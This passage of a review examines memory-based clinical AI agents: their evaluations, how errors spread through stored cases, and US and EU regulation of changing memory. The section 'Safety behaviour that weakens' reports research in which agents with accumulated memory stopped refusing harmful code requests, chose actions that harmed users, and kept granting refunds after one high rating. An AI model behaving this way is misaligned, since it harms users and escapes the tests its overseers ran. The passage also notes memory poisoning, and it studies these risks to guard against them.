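
Merging saved a lot of space at almost no cost in accuracy.

The improvement is large, but it took many corrections. The test used 428 images from only 8 patients. Without merging, each entry is one correction, so someone would have had to redraw the left atrium 114 times, or about 14 times per patient. The researchers used the dataset's correct outlines in place of a person's corrections, and applied one whenever the model scored below 50%. A real clinician would probably also want to correct an outline that scored 60%, might draw the correction less accurately, and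 would need time to draw it.

Much of the benefit probably went to the patient whose images the clinician had just corrected. Each patient's images are frames from one ultrasound recording, and neighbouring frames look very similar. The left atrium scores support this. With merged corrections, all eight patients averaged 73.45% and the last five averaged 69.73%, so the first three averaged about 80%. With the starting memory alone, the first three averaged about 14%, so the first patient scored at most 43% before any corrections. If corrections had helped only later patients, the second and third would have needed to average about 98%, which is implausible because the system scores only about 90% on the left atrium in the ultrasounds it was trained for.

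This is still useful to someone outlining a whole recording, but it doesn't show how much the memory helps the next patient. To measure that, Chen and colleagues would have to score each new patient before correcting any of that patient's images.

The study also compared MemSeg-Agent with two systems designed to learn new tasks by changing their weights, which scored 19.90% and 15.57% at the new site. Those systems appear to have received no corrections, so the comparison doesn't show that memory is better than retraining. A fair test would require fine-tuning a model on the same corrections that MemSeg-Agent received.

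### Epilepsy treatment in Uganda

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests both building a memory on site and moving it to another hospital. The system, MANANA, reads doctors' notes on children with epilepsy in Uganda and predicts which of ten drugs, or which combination, the doctor will prescribe. Specialists are scarce there, and most public tests of medical AI use data from richer countries. Neurologists who reviewed an ordinary language model's answers found that its mistakes often reflected Western prescribing habits.

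MANANA uses one frozen model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in three roles. The Predictor proposes three treatments. The Inspector compares them with the doctor's prescription and writes a candidate lesson. The lesson goes into an evidence buffer, a list that the software only adds to and never shows to the Predictor. After each batch of visits, the Architect searches the buffer for recurring lessons and may turn them into a rule for the Predictor.

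A rule needs support from at least two visits, which prevents one unusual visit from changing how the system treats everyone. One unusual patient could still do so, because both visits may be by the same child. One resulting rule is to add levetiracetam before changing carbamazepine when a patient tolerates carbamazepine but their focal epilepsy is only partly controlled.

In a second version, MANANA-Multi, the Architect writes instructions for up to about five helpers instead of a list of rules. Each helper extracts one kind of information from the notes and passes it to the Predictor.

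The system learned from 150 visits by 50 children at one hospital. Rajesh and colleagues then tested it on other patients there and, without further learning, on patients at a second hospital. An answer counted as right if any of its three proposals contained exactly the drugs the doctor had prescribed.

| Hospital and visit | Basic instructions | Instructions refined with clinicians | MANANA-Multi |
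|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, visit 1 | 37.1% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| First hospital, visit 2 | 50.7% | 74.4% | 87.3% |
| First hospital, visit 3 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 89.6% |
| Second hospital, visit 1 | 44.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| Second hospital, visit 2 | 50.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% |
| Second hospital, visit 3 | 51.9% | 71.8% | 84.3% |

Over all three visits, MANANA-Multi beat the basic instructions by 38.8 points at the first Ugandan hospital and 33.7 at the second. Most of the benefit carried over, whereas DxEvolve's memory lost almost half of its benefit between Boston and Beijing. The two Ugandan hospitals have more in common, including the drugs available, than the hospitals in Boston and Beijing.

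The basic instructions are a weak comparison, though, because a prompt that the researchers had refined with clinicians achieved more than half of the improvement without any learning. MANANA beat DSPy, an established method for improving prompts automatically, by only 3.3 points at the first hospital and 2.1 at the second, and the difference at the second could be due to chance.

XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, learned from the same children, but its success rate dropped more at the second hospital. At first visits where the doctor prescribed a single drug, its rate fell from 70.2% at the first hospital to 41.5% at the second, while MANANA-Multi's fell from 89.7% to 87.3%. XGBoost used only six facts from the notes, including the age at the first seizure, which was missing from 14% of visits at the first hospital and 84% at the second. A language model can use whatever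 else is in the notes, which probably explains part of its advantage.

Requiring two supporting visits may also make rules easier to transfer. Without this requirement, the version of MANANA with a plain list of rules lost 2 to 4 points at the first hospital and 4 to 11 at the second. MANANA-Multi lost 4 to 9 points across the two hospitals, but its losses were no larger at the second.

Rajesh and colleagues also repeated the learning process on epilepsy patients at the Boston hospital. There, MANANA-Multi raised the share of correct answers from 36.0% to 47.3%, a much smaller gain than in Uganda. We would expect this if many of the Ugandan lessons correct Western habits. But the Boston task was also different, with 15 possible drugs and notes from hospital admissions.

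A memory may also need to work with a new model. In five of six comparisons, a smaller model did better with MANANA's rules than with rules it had learned itself. A hospital might therefore be able to keep its memory when it replaces its model, once it has tested the memory with the new model.

### Prescriptions that stay the same

Doctors often continue a treatment, which makes later visits easy to predict. At the first hospital, the drugs stayed the same at 85.1% of second and third visits, so a program that copied the last prescription would have been right that often with one guess. With three guesses, MANANA-Multi was right about 88% of the time according to the paper's main results, but 81.7% according to a table in its appendix. At the second hospital, copying would have been right 76.6% of the time.

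The visits where the doctor changed the drugs are a better test. On those, MANANA-Multi was right 39.0% of the time at the first hospital and 55.6% at the second, compared with 33.9% and 46.4% for the instructions refined with clinicians. The memory helped with treatment changes, but the system still missed more than half of them at the first hospital.

### Leaving the decision to a doctor

MANANA can also defer, which means passing a case to a specialist when its confidence is low. It estimates its confidence by consulting several memory snapshots from different stages of learning. The same frozen model answers once with each of the five best snapshots, and the confidence in a set of drugs y is

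confidence(y) = Σ_k w_k × (sum of the position weights where snapshot k proposes y)

where w_k reflects how well snapshot k did on 20 validation patients. The position weights are 0.85 for the first proposal, 0.11 for the second and 0.04 for the third. Suppose the five snapshots have equal weight. If four of them put carbamazepine first and one puts it second, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 70%.

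The table shows how often MANANA-Multi's first choice matched the doctor's.

| Cases the system keeps | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

Only the second hospital's figures, 95% and 99%, appear in the abstract. At the first hospital, one in ten of the system's answers still differed from the doctor's after it had deferred half of the cases. At both hospitals, it would have been right on only about half of the deferred cases, so it was deferring the cases it was more likely to get wrong.

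However, the cases it kept were probably easy. Confidence can't exceed 85% if every snapshot proposes a set of drugs only once, so to get above 95%, snapshots must propose the same drugs more than once, perhaps at different doses. That seems most likely when a child is doing well and continuing the treatment is the obvious choice. Identifying such visits could still save specialists time. But Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs after the fact, and a clinic would have to set them in advance and keep checking them as its patients changed. The researchers also state that the system is not validated for prescribing on its own.

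### Learning from what local doctors prescribe

MANANA uses the doctor's prescription as feedback, so it learns what doctors at the hospital prescribe, whether or not that is the best treatment. One of the neurologists pointed out that valproate is more widely available than levetiracetam in Uganda because the national formulary provides it. An agent that learns to suggest valproate will recommend a drug the family can get. But if the supply of levetiracetam improves, the agent will keep suggesting valproate until it has seen enough new prescriptions.

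A system that learns from prescriptions also learns doctors' mistakes. In one case, the other neurologist slightly disagreed with the doctor's decision to leave the doses unchanged while the child was still having seizures. MANANA's score covers the choice of drugs, not the dose, but the same problem arises when a doctor continues a drug that isn't working. The Inspector would then mark a better suggestion as an error, and two such visits could produce a rule.

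When a model's proposed treatment differs from the doctor's, it is often still acceptable. Two neurologists reviewed the ordinary language model's proposals for 20 children, 13 of whom the researchers had chosen because the model had predicted their prescriptions incorrectly. The neurologists nevertheless accepted the model's answer in 104 of 120 judgments. Part of what MANANA learned may therefore be which of several acceptable treatments the local doctors prefer.

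Rajesh and colleagues found that MANANA-Multi matched the doctor in 86.0% of visits where the notes recorded fewer seizures or none. These visits made up 92% of the later visits with a recorded seizure status, so they hardly differ from the whole group. The seizure status describes the period before the visit, so it can't show whether the new prescription worked.

The researchers plan to predict seizures directly, which would be a better target, but the result takes months and depends on the child's treatment. In the meantime, a hospital could add a reason to each rule, such as "valproate, because the clinic stocks it". Staff would then know which rules to review when the supply changes. The prescriptions don't contain these reasons, so a doctor or pharmacist would have to add them.

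### How a new hospital differs from gradual drift

Conventional models can vary as much between hospitals as they do over time, but a test at a new site is an imperfect substitute for a test of drift. In some ways it is harsher. The move from Boston to Beijing changed the patients, the record system and the language all at once, which is more change than most hospitals go through in several years.

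When the software moves to a different hospital, the date is known, so staff can start with an empty memory or review the old one before using it. Patient drift has no such date, and the memory fills up with a mixture of current and outdated entries. The software cannot easily distinguish them because they come from the same hospital and use the same wording.

The tests also required little unlearning. The signs of appendicitis are much the same in Boston and Beijing, so most of DxEvolve's lessons remained correct. The inputs differed, as did the mix of diseases (72% of patients with a disease its lessons covered had pancreatitis), but there was probably little concept shift. MANANA did have to learn answers that differed from the ones its model favoured, but the model's preferences came from its original training. MANANA's memory and MemSeg-Agent's store of corrections both started empty,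 so neither system had to discard lessons that had once been right.

*MedEvoEval* (2026) comes closer to testing drift, because it changes the conditions partway through a simulated stream of patients. Updates during the changed period improved the agent's performance whether or not it could retrieve memories, so the improvement can't all be due to memory.

Hospital records would allow a more direct test. The Beijing patients' records date from 2020 to 2024, but 293 patients are too few to divide by year. Researchers could test around a change with a known date, such as the 2016 redefinition of sepsis or a change in a Ugandan clinic's drug supply. They could compare an agent that kept its memory from before the change with one that started with an empty memory on that day.

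## Tests with wrong, outdated or unsafe memories

Suppose nobody had ordered the blood test for carbon monoxide. The man goes home with the agent's diagnosis of viral illness, which the software records as correct. When the woman from his block arrives nine days later, retrieval finds his record and the model copies the diagnosis. Her doctor sees no reason to object, so the software stores a second success. For the next neighbour, retrieval finds two records with the same diagnosis, although nobody has tested any of these patients for carbon monoxide. Retraining a model on its own results can create a similar loop, but an error in a memory can affect the next patient.

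### Agents that copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents follow stored examples and what happens when some examples are wrong. One of their three agents, EHRAgent, answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code that searches a database. It worked through 2,392 questions on an older release of the Boston hospital's records, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each question, the agent received four similar earlier questions and the code it had written for them.

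Every run started with the same 100 solved examples. The researchers then compared four policies for adding to them:

| What the software added | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 100 |
| Every answer | 13.04% | 2,411 |
| Answers where the model judged the task complete | 31.35% | 1,881 |
| Answers that contained the known solution | 38.86% | 1,012 |

The model performed worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing. The last policy, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, performed best and kept about half as many records as the model's own check did.

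At an accuracy of 31.35%, the agent got about 750 questions right, but the model's own check accepted 1,781 new records, so at least 1,031 of them (58%) were wrong. The memory still nearly doubled the agent's accuracy, perhaps because a faulty program can show how the database's tables fit together. A wrong diagnosis probably contains less useful information.

Xiong and colleagues call the underlying behaviour "experience following". When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output. For EHRAgent, they measured this with a tool that detects plagiarism in code.

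They tested directly how errors spread in another agent, which plans a car's path. They reran each policy with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent fell further and further behind the version with corrected examples when every answer was stored or a language model was the checker, but it caught up under the strict check. A weak check can help one agent and harm another. With the language model's check, this agent's success rate was 37.03%, lower than the 40.53% it achieved with no learning at all.

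### What a checker lets through

A short calculation shows where wrong entries collect. If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of right answers that the checker admits, and w the share of wrong answers that it admits, then

share of stored cases that are wrong = w × (1 − a) / (w × (1 − a) + c × a)

Take a checker that admits 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Model's accuracy | Right answers stored per 100 patients | Wrong answers stored | Share wrong |
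|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 38 | 6 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 9.5 | 66.7% |

The memory is least reliable for the cases where the model most needs help. A hospital that checked a random sample of entries might find 2.6% of them wrong and be satisfied, without noticing that entries for one recurring subtype were wrong five times as often.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the checker is equally good on every kind of case. A second model or a busy doctor will often accept the same wrong answer that the first model gave, such as "viral illness". If the checker admitted half of the wrong answers on the 40% subtype, 44% of the stored cases would be wrong. EHRAgent's check admitted at least 63% of its wrong answers.

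Errors can then become more or less common over time. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when given a correct record and 5% of the time when given a wrong one, and for each round of patients it uses the records from the round before. On the 40% subtype, storing everything would lower accuracy to 39% in the next round and eventually to 33%. With the original checker, accuracy would rise to 78% in the next round and eventually to 89%.

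### Verdicts, corrections and late outcomes

The most direct comparison of feedback types is a non-clinical test with simulated bank customers, which Tablan and colleagues reported in July 2026. Corrections raised the success rate more than right-or-wrong verdicts did. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large, an open model, never solved without a memory, it solved 22 with corrections and only 5 with verdicts.

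However, lessons from verdicts lasted better. In the paper, an agent that had learned from verdicts repeated a success in the next round 88% of the time (23 of 26), compared with 65% (28 of 43) for one that had learned from corrections. These rates are not directly comparable, because an agent given only verdicts can keep only solutions it found itself, and those were probably for easier tasks.

The feedback in this test was always correct and arrived right after each conversation, and the researchers ran each condition only once. A hospital would have much weaker signals. Suppose it counts a diagnosis as right if the patient doesn't come back within a week. Perhaps 95% of correctly diagnosed patients stay away, but so do 70% of misdiagnosed ones, because most illnesses clear up by themselves. If the hospital used this signal to decide which cases to store from the subtype with 40% accuracy,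 53% of the stored cases would be wrong.

When diagnoses take time to confirm, the software can either show the model recent unconfirmed cases or withhold them. Showing them is the policy that did worst for EHRAgent, but withholding them means the agent learns nothing from its latest patients. A reasonable compromise is to keep the model from using these cases as precedents but alert staff when several look alike, since they could be the start of an outbreak or the result of a faulty heater.

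### Doctors' decisions as the standard

Checking the agent's answer against the medical record assumes that the record is right. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RealICU*, tested that assumption for treatment decisions in intensive care. Senior intensive-care physicians, who knew how each stay had turned out, reviewed 930 half-hour periods from the stays of 94 patients, again from the Boston hospital. At least two of five physicians labelled each period, and the researchers dropped periods on which the physicians disagreed.

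The physicians rated 72.45% of the 2,196 recorded actions as best practice, 22.36% as acceptable and 5.19% as potentially harmful. One period in ten contained at least one potentially harmful action. The researchers deliberately chose mostly periods with many interventions, so these rates do not represent intensive care as a whole.

An agent that stored those actions as correct answers would learn something potentially harmful from about one in 19 of them, and a checker that used the same record could never catch it. MANANA and SEA both face this risk because they learn from doctors' recorded prescriptions and diagnoses.

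Hindsight is also an imperfect standard. A doctor may have made the best decision on the facts available at the time and still look wrong once the patient's whole stay is known. If the agent stored every such decision as a mistake, it could learn to avoid a good treatment because of one unlucky patient. Reviewers would need to separate decisions that were wrong given what the doctor knew from those that merely turned out badly, and the agent should draw lessons about what to do only from the first group.

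Physician review is also expensive, so Shen and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read complete stays and label many more periods. Its labels scored at least 0.895 against the physicians' on every task, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. A hospital could use a model this way after patients leave, to pick out doubtful cases for a doctor to check before they enter the memory.

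### One patient's changing facts

The memories described so far carry lessons from one patient to another. A different kind holds a single patient's history, so that an agent can follow the patient through a long illness. This kind can go wrong even if every entry was true when someone wrote it.

Insulin is a simple example. If a doctor raises a patient's dose, a search for "insulin dose" finds both the old and the new figure, and nothing in the wording shows which one applies. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, built a system called STAM to deal with this. It keeps two stores, ACTIVE for current facts and HISTORY for facts that something newer has replaced or resolved. A new entry in the record goes through four steps:

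1. A language model splits the entry into single facts.
2. The software links each fact to related current ones, for example a drug to the condition it treats or to the test that monitors it.
3. It looks for older facts that the new one might affect, both by similar wording and by following the links.
4. The model decides which of these facts no longer hold. The software moves them to HISTORY with the reason and, where there is one, a link to the replacement.

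The links matter because one change can make other facts outdated. When a patient stops taking a blood thinner, the plan for regular clotting tests may no longer apply, even though the two notes share few words.

On a benchmark of synthetic patients with chronic diseases, STAM found 53.9% of the facts that newer ones had replaced, while a fixed rule found 28.6%. STAM also wrongly archived fewer current facts, 7.6% compared with 17.6% for the rule. It still missed almost half of the replaced facts, but the researchers used a very small model, with 1.7 billion weights, to maintain the memory stores, and a larger one might do better.

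Archiving an old fact is much safer than deleting it. When GPT-5 answered questions about real hospital records using only the ACTIVE store, its score fell from 85.3 to 53.5, because many of the questions were about earlier events. STAM therefore deletes facts in a separate, cautious step, which removed 2.3% of stored facts in one test. After the deletions, 20 answers improved and 14 got worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A language model, not a clinician, judged which facts were safe to delete.

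A strong model may not need such a system if the record is short enough to read in full. GPT-5 did better with the full record (or as much of it as fitted) than with STAM on three of four benchmarks, and the difference on the fourth was not significant. A small model did better with STAM on two benchmarks and with the full record on the other two.

*MedCache* (2026) kept the questions and right answers the same while adding more and more outdated evidence, along with evidence from irrelevant specialties. The accuracy of plain retrieval fell from 54.2% to 20.8%, and that of a model given the full record fell from 41.7% to 33.3%. The MedCache system, which stores the period for which each fact is valid, stayed at 70.8%. All of these figures are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so there may have been only 24 questions, of which plain retrieval got 13 right at first and 5 at the end. MedCache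 also sorts facts by specialty, so its tracking of dates may not explain all of its advantage.

### When a patient's memory fixes an early mistake in place

Shen and colleagues also built a structured memory for intensive care, called ICU-Evo, which holds recent measurements, trends, critical events, summaries and hypotheses about the patient. It made the agent better at naming urgent problems, but a larger share of the treatments it recommended were ones that the physicians had marked as dangerous for that patient:

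| Model | Harmful share, plain retrieval | Harmful share, ICU-Evo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.5% | 11.7% |

According to the researchers, the agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and recommend the whole standard treatment package before ruling out reasons against it. They also describe agents anchoring, or keeping an early interpretation of a patient despite later evidence. The stored hypotheses seem to contribute to this. Without them, Qwen3-235B suggested a suitable action in 60.1% of periods, compared with 52.6% with them, although the harmful share of its recommendations also rose slightly.

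The size of the increase in harm is doubtful. Each configuration ran once, and removing any one of the five parts of Gemini's memory lowered its harmful share from 30.0% to below 10%. It would be strange for five different parts to have almost the same effect. The paper also gives scores identical to three decimal places for the actions recommended by Gemini and GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo, which may be a copying error.

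A mistake in a shared lesson can endanger more patients than a mistake in one patient's history, because it reaches everyone the lesson seems to fit. Shared lessons are also harder to keep current. Software can compare a new insulin prescription with the old one because both are in the same record. A lesson about faulty heaters becomes outdated when the landlord replaces them, but no patient's record mentions the replacement. The hospital will find out only if someone reports it, or after the lesson has been wrong for several patients.

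### Lessons that must predict something

One way to limit bad shared lessons is to test each one before relying on it. StepLearn, the system Zhao and colleagues present in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, does this by turning every lesson into a prediction. Each lesson consists of the situation in which it applies, the advice, and an effect that the software should then be able to observe.

StepLearn makes two copies of a new lesson. The agent may use the first copy immediately, but only until the current task ends. The software hides the second copy from the agent and tests it on later tasks. When the agent takes the kind of action that the lesson is about, the software records the lesson's prediction beforehand and compares it with what follows. The result can support the lesson, contradict it or be inconclusive. The task that produced a lesson can't count as evidence for it, and no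 later task can count more than once. A lesson becomes available for lasting use once at least two tasks and at least 67% of its conclusive tests have supported it. MANANA's evidence buffer also keeps new lessons from the model until they have more support, but it measures support by how often a lesson recurs instead of testing its predictions.

The rule also handles late feedback. If the result is not yet known, StepLearn keeps the test open until the end of the task, and a failure then doesn't automatically count against the lesson.

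If a lesson needs only two successes for approval, a useless one whose prediction comes true half the time by chance has a 25% chance of passing its first two tests. Requiring five successes in a row would reduce this to 3%, but a clinic that sees two suitable patients a month would then need two and a half months to approve a good lesson.

A fixed threshold can also reject useful clinical rules. One example is a rule to test for carbon monoxide when a patient has headache and nausea without fever, which predicts that the test will show a raised level. In the cold week described earlier, 14% of such patients had been poisoned, so the prediction would fail for 86% of them and StepLearn would almost certainly reject the rule. The blood test is still worth doing, because it is cheap and a missed poisoning can kill. For clinical lessons, the threshold would have to depend on how serious each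 kind of mistake is.

Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on websites and simulated household tasks, not on patients. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on 59.9% of web tasks and 84.0% of household tasks, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for EvoTest, the best earlier system. None of their main comparisons removed only the prediction test, so its share of the gain is unknown. When they removed the safeguards that withdraw or demote lessons after approval, success on the household tasks fell to 76.4%. Most of the decline came late, when success dropped from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. A hospital that stopped monitoring a memory after a short test could miss a decline like that.

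### Safety behaviour that weakens

A memory can change how an agent responds to requests unrelated to the lessons it stores. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such harmful side effects of self-improvement "misevolution". They kept a coding agent's model weights fixed while it solved ordinary programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it distilled. When they then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the memory but only 54.4% with it. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

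The content of the lessons may not have been responsible. A long block of programming advice might make any request look like another coding task. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would help settle this. Either way, a hospital that ran safety tests only on the frozen model would not have predicted how it behaved with its memory.

For a second experiment, closer to medicine, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, finance and medicine, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that fitted past success but harmed the user or the organisation, which they never did without the history. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. The researchers designed the histories to expose this problem, so the figure doesn't indicate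 how often it would arise in a clinic, and the models date from 2025.

But it can arise from a single event. In a simulated service job, an agent behaved safely for dozens of conversations, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to hand out refunds. In the same way, a clinic that rated its agent by patient satisfaction could teach it to recommend antibiotics for colds.

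Telling the model to treat memories as references and to decide independently helped somewhat. Harmful choices in the written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Rerunning the safety tests with the memory switched on, whenever the memory has changed substantially, is safer. This takes computing time and someone's attention, and a hospital that did it every week would need automated tests.

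### Controlling what enters and leaves

Someone can mislead a health-record agent about later patients by planting bad entries in its memory. Shao and colleagues list the poisoning of stored knowledge among the known risks to agents. The same controls help against both tampering and honest mistakes.

**Provenance** is a record of which patient each entry came from, which model or person wrote it and when, and what feedback supported it. It can break the loop of copied diagnoses. If the software logs that the model was given the man's record when it diagnosed his neighbour, it can avoid counting her case as independent support for his. Only new evidence, such as a blood test, would then add weight. This slows learning, because some of the discounted agreements would have been genuine.

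**Write permissions** limit who or what can change the memory. Tablan and colleagues' software ignores anything the agent tries to save during a conversation. The agent can write only afterwards, once it has feedback, so that a confident mistake isn't saved as a lesson before anyone has judged it. The agent also can't weaken a verified rule and must save a separate note if a new case conflicts with it. This stops one odd case from weakening a good rule, but it also preserves outdated rules. After the landlord replaced the heaters, conflicting notes would pile up beside the old rule, which the agent couldn't weaken. A named member of staff needs the authority to retire such rules and the time to read the notes.

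**Review** takes more staff time than the other controls. With the example checker and 80% accuracy, a department with 50 patients a day would store 39 cases a day, one of them wrong. At two minutes per case, a doctor would need 78 minutes to review them all and find the error. In the subtype with 40% accuracy, one stored case in seven is wrong, so each error would take about 15 minutes to find. Reviewing the least accurate subtypes first would therefore save time, provided the hospital knows which they are. Even then, a reviewer who sees only the notes would probably approve "viral illness" for the man with the faulty heater.

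**Removal** can be partly automatic. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, the software deleted any record that it had retrieved at least five times with an average success below 70%. With the strict checker, this raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When the software also deleted records not retrieved during the last 200 questions, accuracy was 42.9% with 248 records left. The paper's formula would delete only records that meet both conditions, but a memory that small implies that either was enough. With a language model as the checker, the combined rule lowered accuracy from 31.4% to 29.5%, because an unreliable checker also removes good records.

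These settings would work badly in a hospital. A department with 50 patients a day sees 200 in four days, so the software would have deleted the man's corrected record before his neighbour arrived. For a condition that a clinic sees twice a month, a harmful record could mislead the model about five patients over two and a half months before it was due for deletion. Deleting the record wouldn't help those five patients, and to find and recall them the hospital would need a log of which entries the model received for every patient. That log is also confidential patient data.

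## Regulation and hospital oversight of changing memory

An agent can pass a hospital's tests in March and behave differently in June, even if its weights haven't changed. Medical-device regulators review a particular version of a product, so it matters whether an agent with new records in its memory is still the product they reviewed. The rules in the United States, the EU and the UK don't settle this for a memory of past cases, so we have to infer the answer from rules that are mostly about changes to models.

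### When a new entry changes the device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, unless an exemption applies. The manufacturer generally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This test depends on what a change does, not where it is stored, so a memory entry that turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one, or the reverse, could well meet it.

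A manufacturer could argue that memory entries are only inputs, like the patient's own notes, and that the software still works exactly as it did when the FDA authorized it. This argument is fair when the memory holds one patient's history, but less convincing when it carries lessons between patients, because the memory then serves the same purpose as retraining. If the manufacturer tested the agent with an empty memory, the results are weak evidence of how it performs with 2,000 entries.

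Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get permission for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** which changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, make each change, test it and release it.
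- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission. The plan must state whether software or people will make each change, whether the change will apply everywhere or only at some sites, and how often changes will happen. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but suggests setting boundaries for them and discussing them with the agency early. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

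The main text of the 2024 guidance doesn't mention a memory of past cases. It defines "continuous learning" as automatic modification of the AI model, and it's debatable whether a text file stored beside the model counts as part of the model. But a plan covers modifications to the device, which includes more than the model, so it could probably cover changes to a memory. The FDA's closest example is better performance after retraining on new data from the same kind of patient.

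The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan must still specify whether changes are automatic and local, and a change outside the plan still needs a new submission. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorized plans through all three of its main routes to market, but this doesn't show that the FDA would accept one for a memory.

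### A draft plan for a memory

A short plan for the carbon monoxide agent might look like this. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the FDA.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| What staff may add | Records of local patients whose diagnosis a test has confirmed, and diagnostic rules based on such records |
| What the plan excludes | Treatment advice, new uses, and changes to the model, its instructions or the retrieval software |
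| Who decides | A named doctor approves every entry |
| Where and how often | Each hospital has its own memory and releases a new version at most once a week |
| Limits | 20 new entries per release and 2,000 in total; each entry expires after a year unless a doctor renews it |
| Acceptance tests | On 600 fixed cases, accuracy at most 1 percentage point below both the last version and the original; no new misses on a list of dangerous diagnoses |
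| Rollback | Staff keep the last eight versions and can restore any of them within an hour |
| Information for users | A note with each release lists the new entries and the test results |

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. The comparison with the original is important for a memory because it changes in many small steps. If each weekly release lost 0.3 points, each would pass a test against the previous week's version, but the agent would be almost 16 points worse after a year.

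The test for dangerous diagnoses has no tolerance because better diagnosis of colds shouldn't compensate for a missed poisoning. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, defend the same principle for language-model systems generally. They set fixed limits on the probability of severe harms and compare only systems that stay within those limits. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

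In a statement on its earlier draft guidance on change control plans, the FDA wrote that devices could "learn and adapt to local conditions", which is what a hospital wants from a memory. But a plan belongs to the manufacturer, which would be responsible for 1,560 versions a year if 30 hospitals each released one every week. A hospital that added entries outside the plan would probably be using an unauthorized version of the device. Changing the plan itself, for example to allow treatment advice, would generally require a new submission.

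### Software that is not a device

These rules do not cover some decision-support software. In 2016, Congress excluded such software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) dates the revision of this guidance to 6 January.

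Evo-MedAgent would not qualify for the FDA's exemption for clinical decision support software because it reads X-rays. An agent that reads only notes might qualify, but its memory could still be an obstacle. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), exempt software can't base diagnostic recommendations on information from outside "well-understood and accepted sources". A published guideline should meet that standard. A single patient's recent record probably doesn't, though this is an inference, not an FDA ruling. An agent whose rules all cite guidelines would have a better claim to the exemption than one that relies on stored cases.

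The FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). If an agent falls outside the rules, the FDA won't review its memory, and any testing is up to the vendor and the hospital.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the question. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.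 This exemption works much like an American change control plan.

None of these provisions mentions weights or memory, and the Act doesn't define "continue to learn". But its definition of an AI system refers to adaptiveness after deployment, and an agent that answers differently because of last week's patients seems to fit. Article 15(4) fits even better. It requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and an agent that stores its own diagnoses uses them as part of its input in later cases.

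These duties don't yet apply to medical agents. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that requires review by an independent body. If that body certifies a device individually, the manufacturer needs the body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. Like the American test, this one depends on the effect of the change. The regulation has no rule specifically for a memory.

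Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. Attaching the hospital's own memory to a vendor's agent could count as such a modification. The Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a hospital makes for its own use from many requirements, but the hospital may not transfer those devices to another legal entity. If the memory counts as part of the device, a hospital using this exemption couldn't simply share the lessons stored in it with a hospital that is a separate legal entity.

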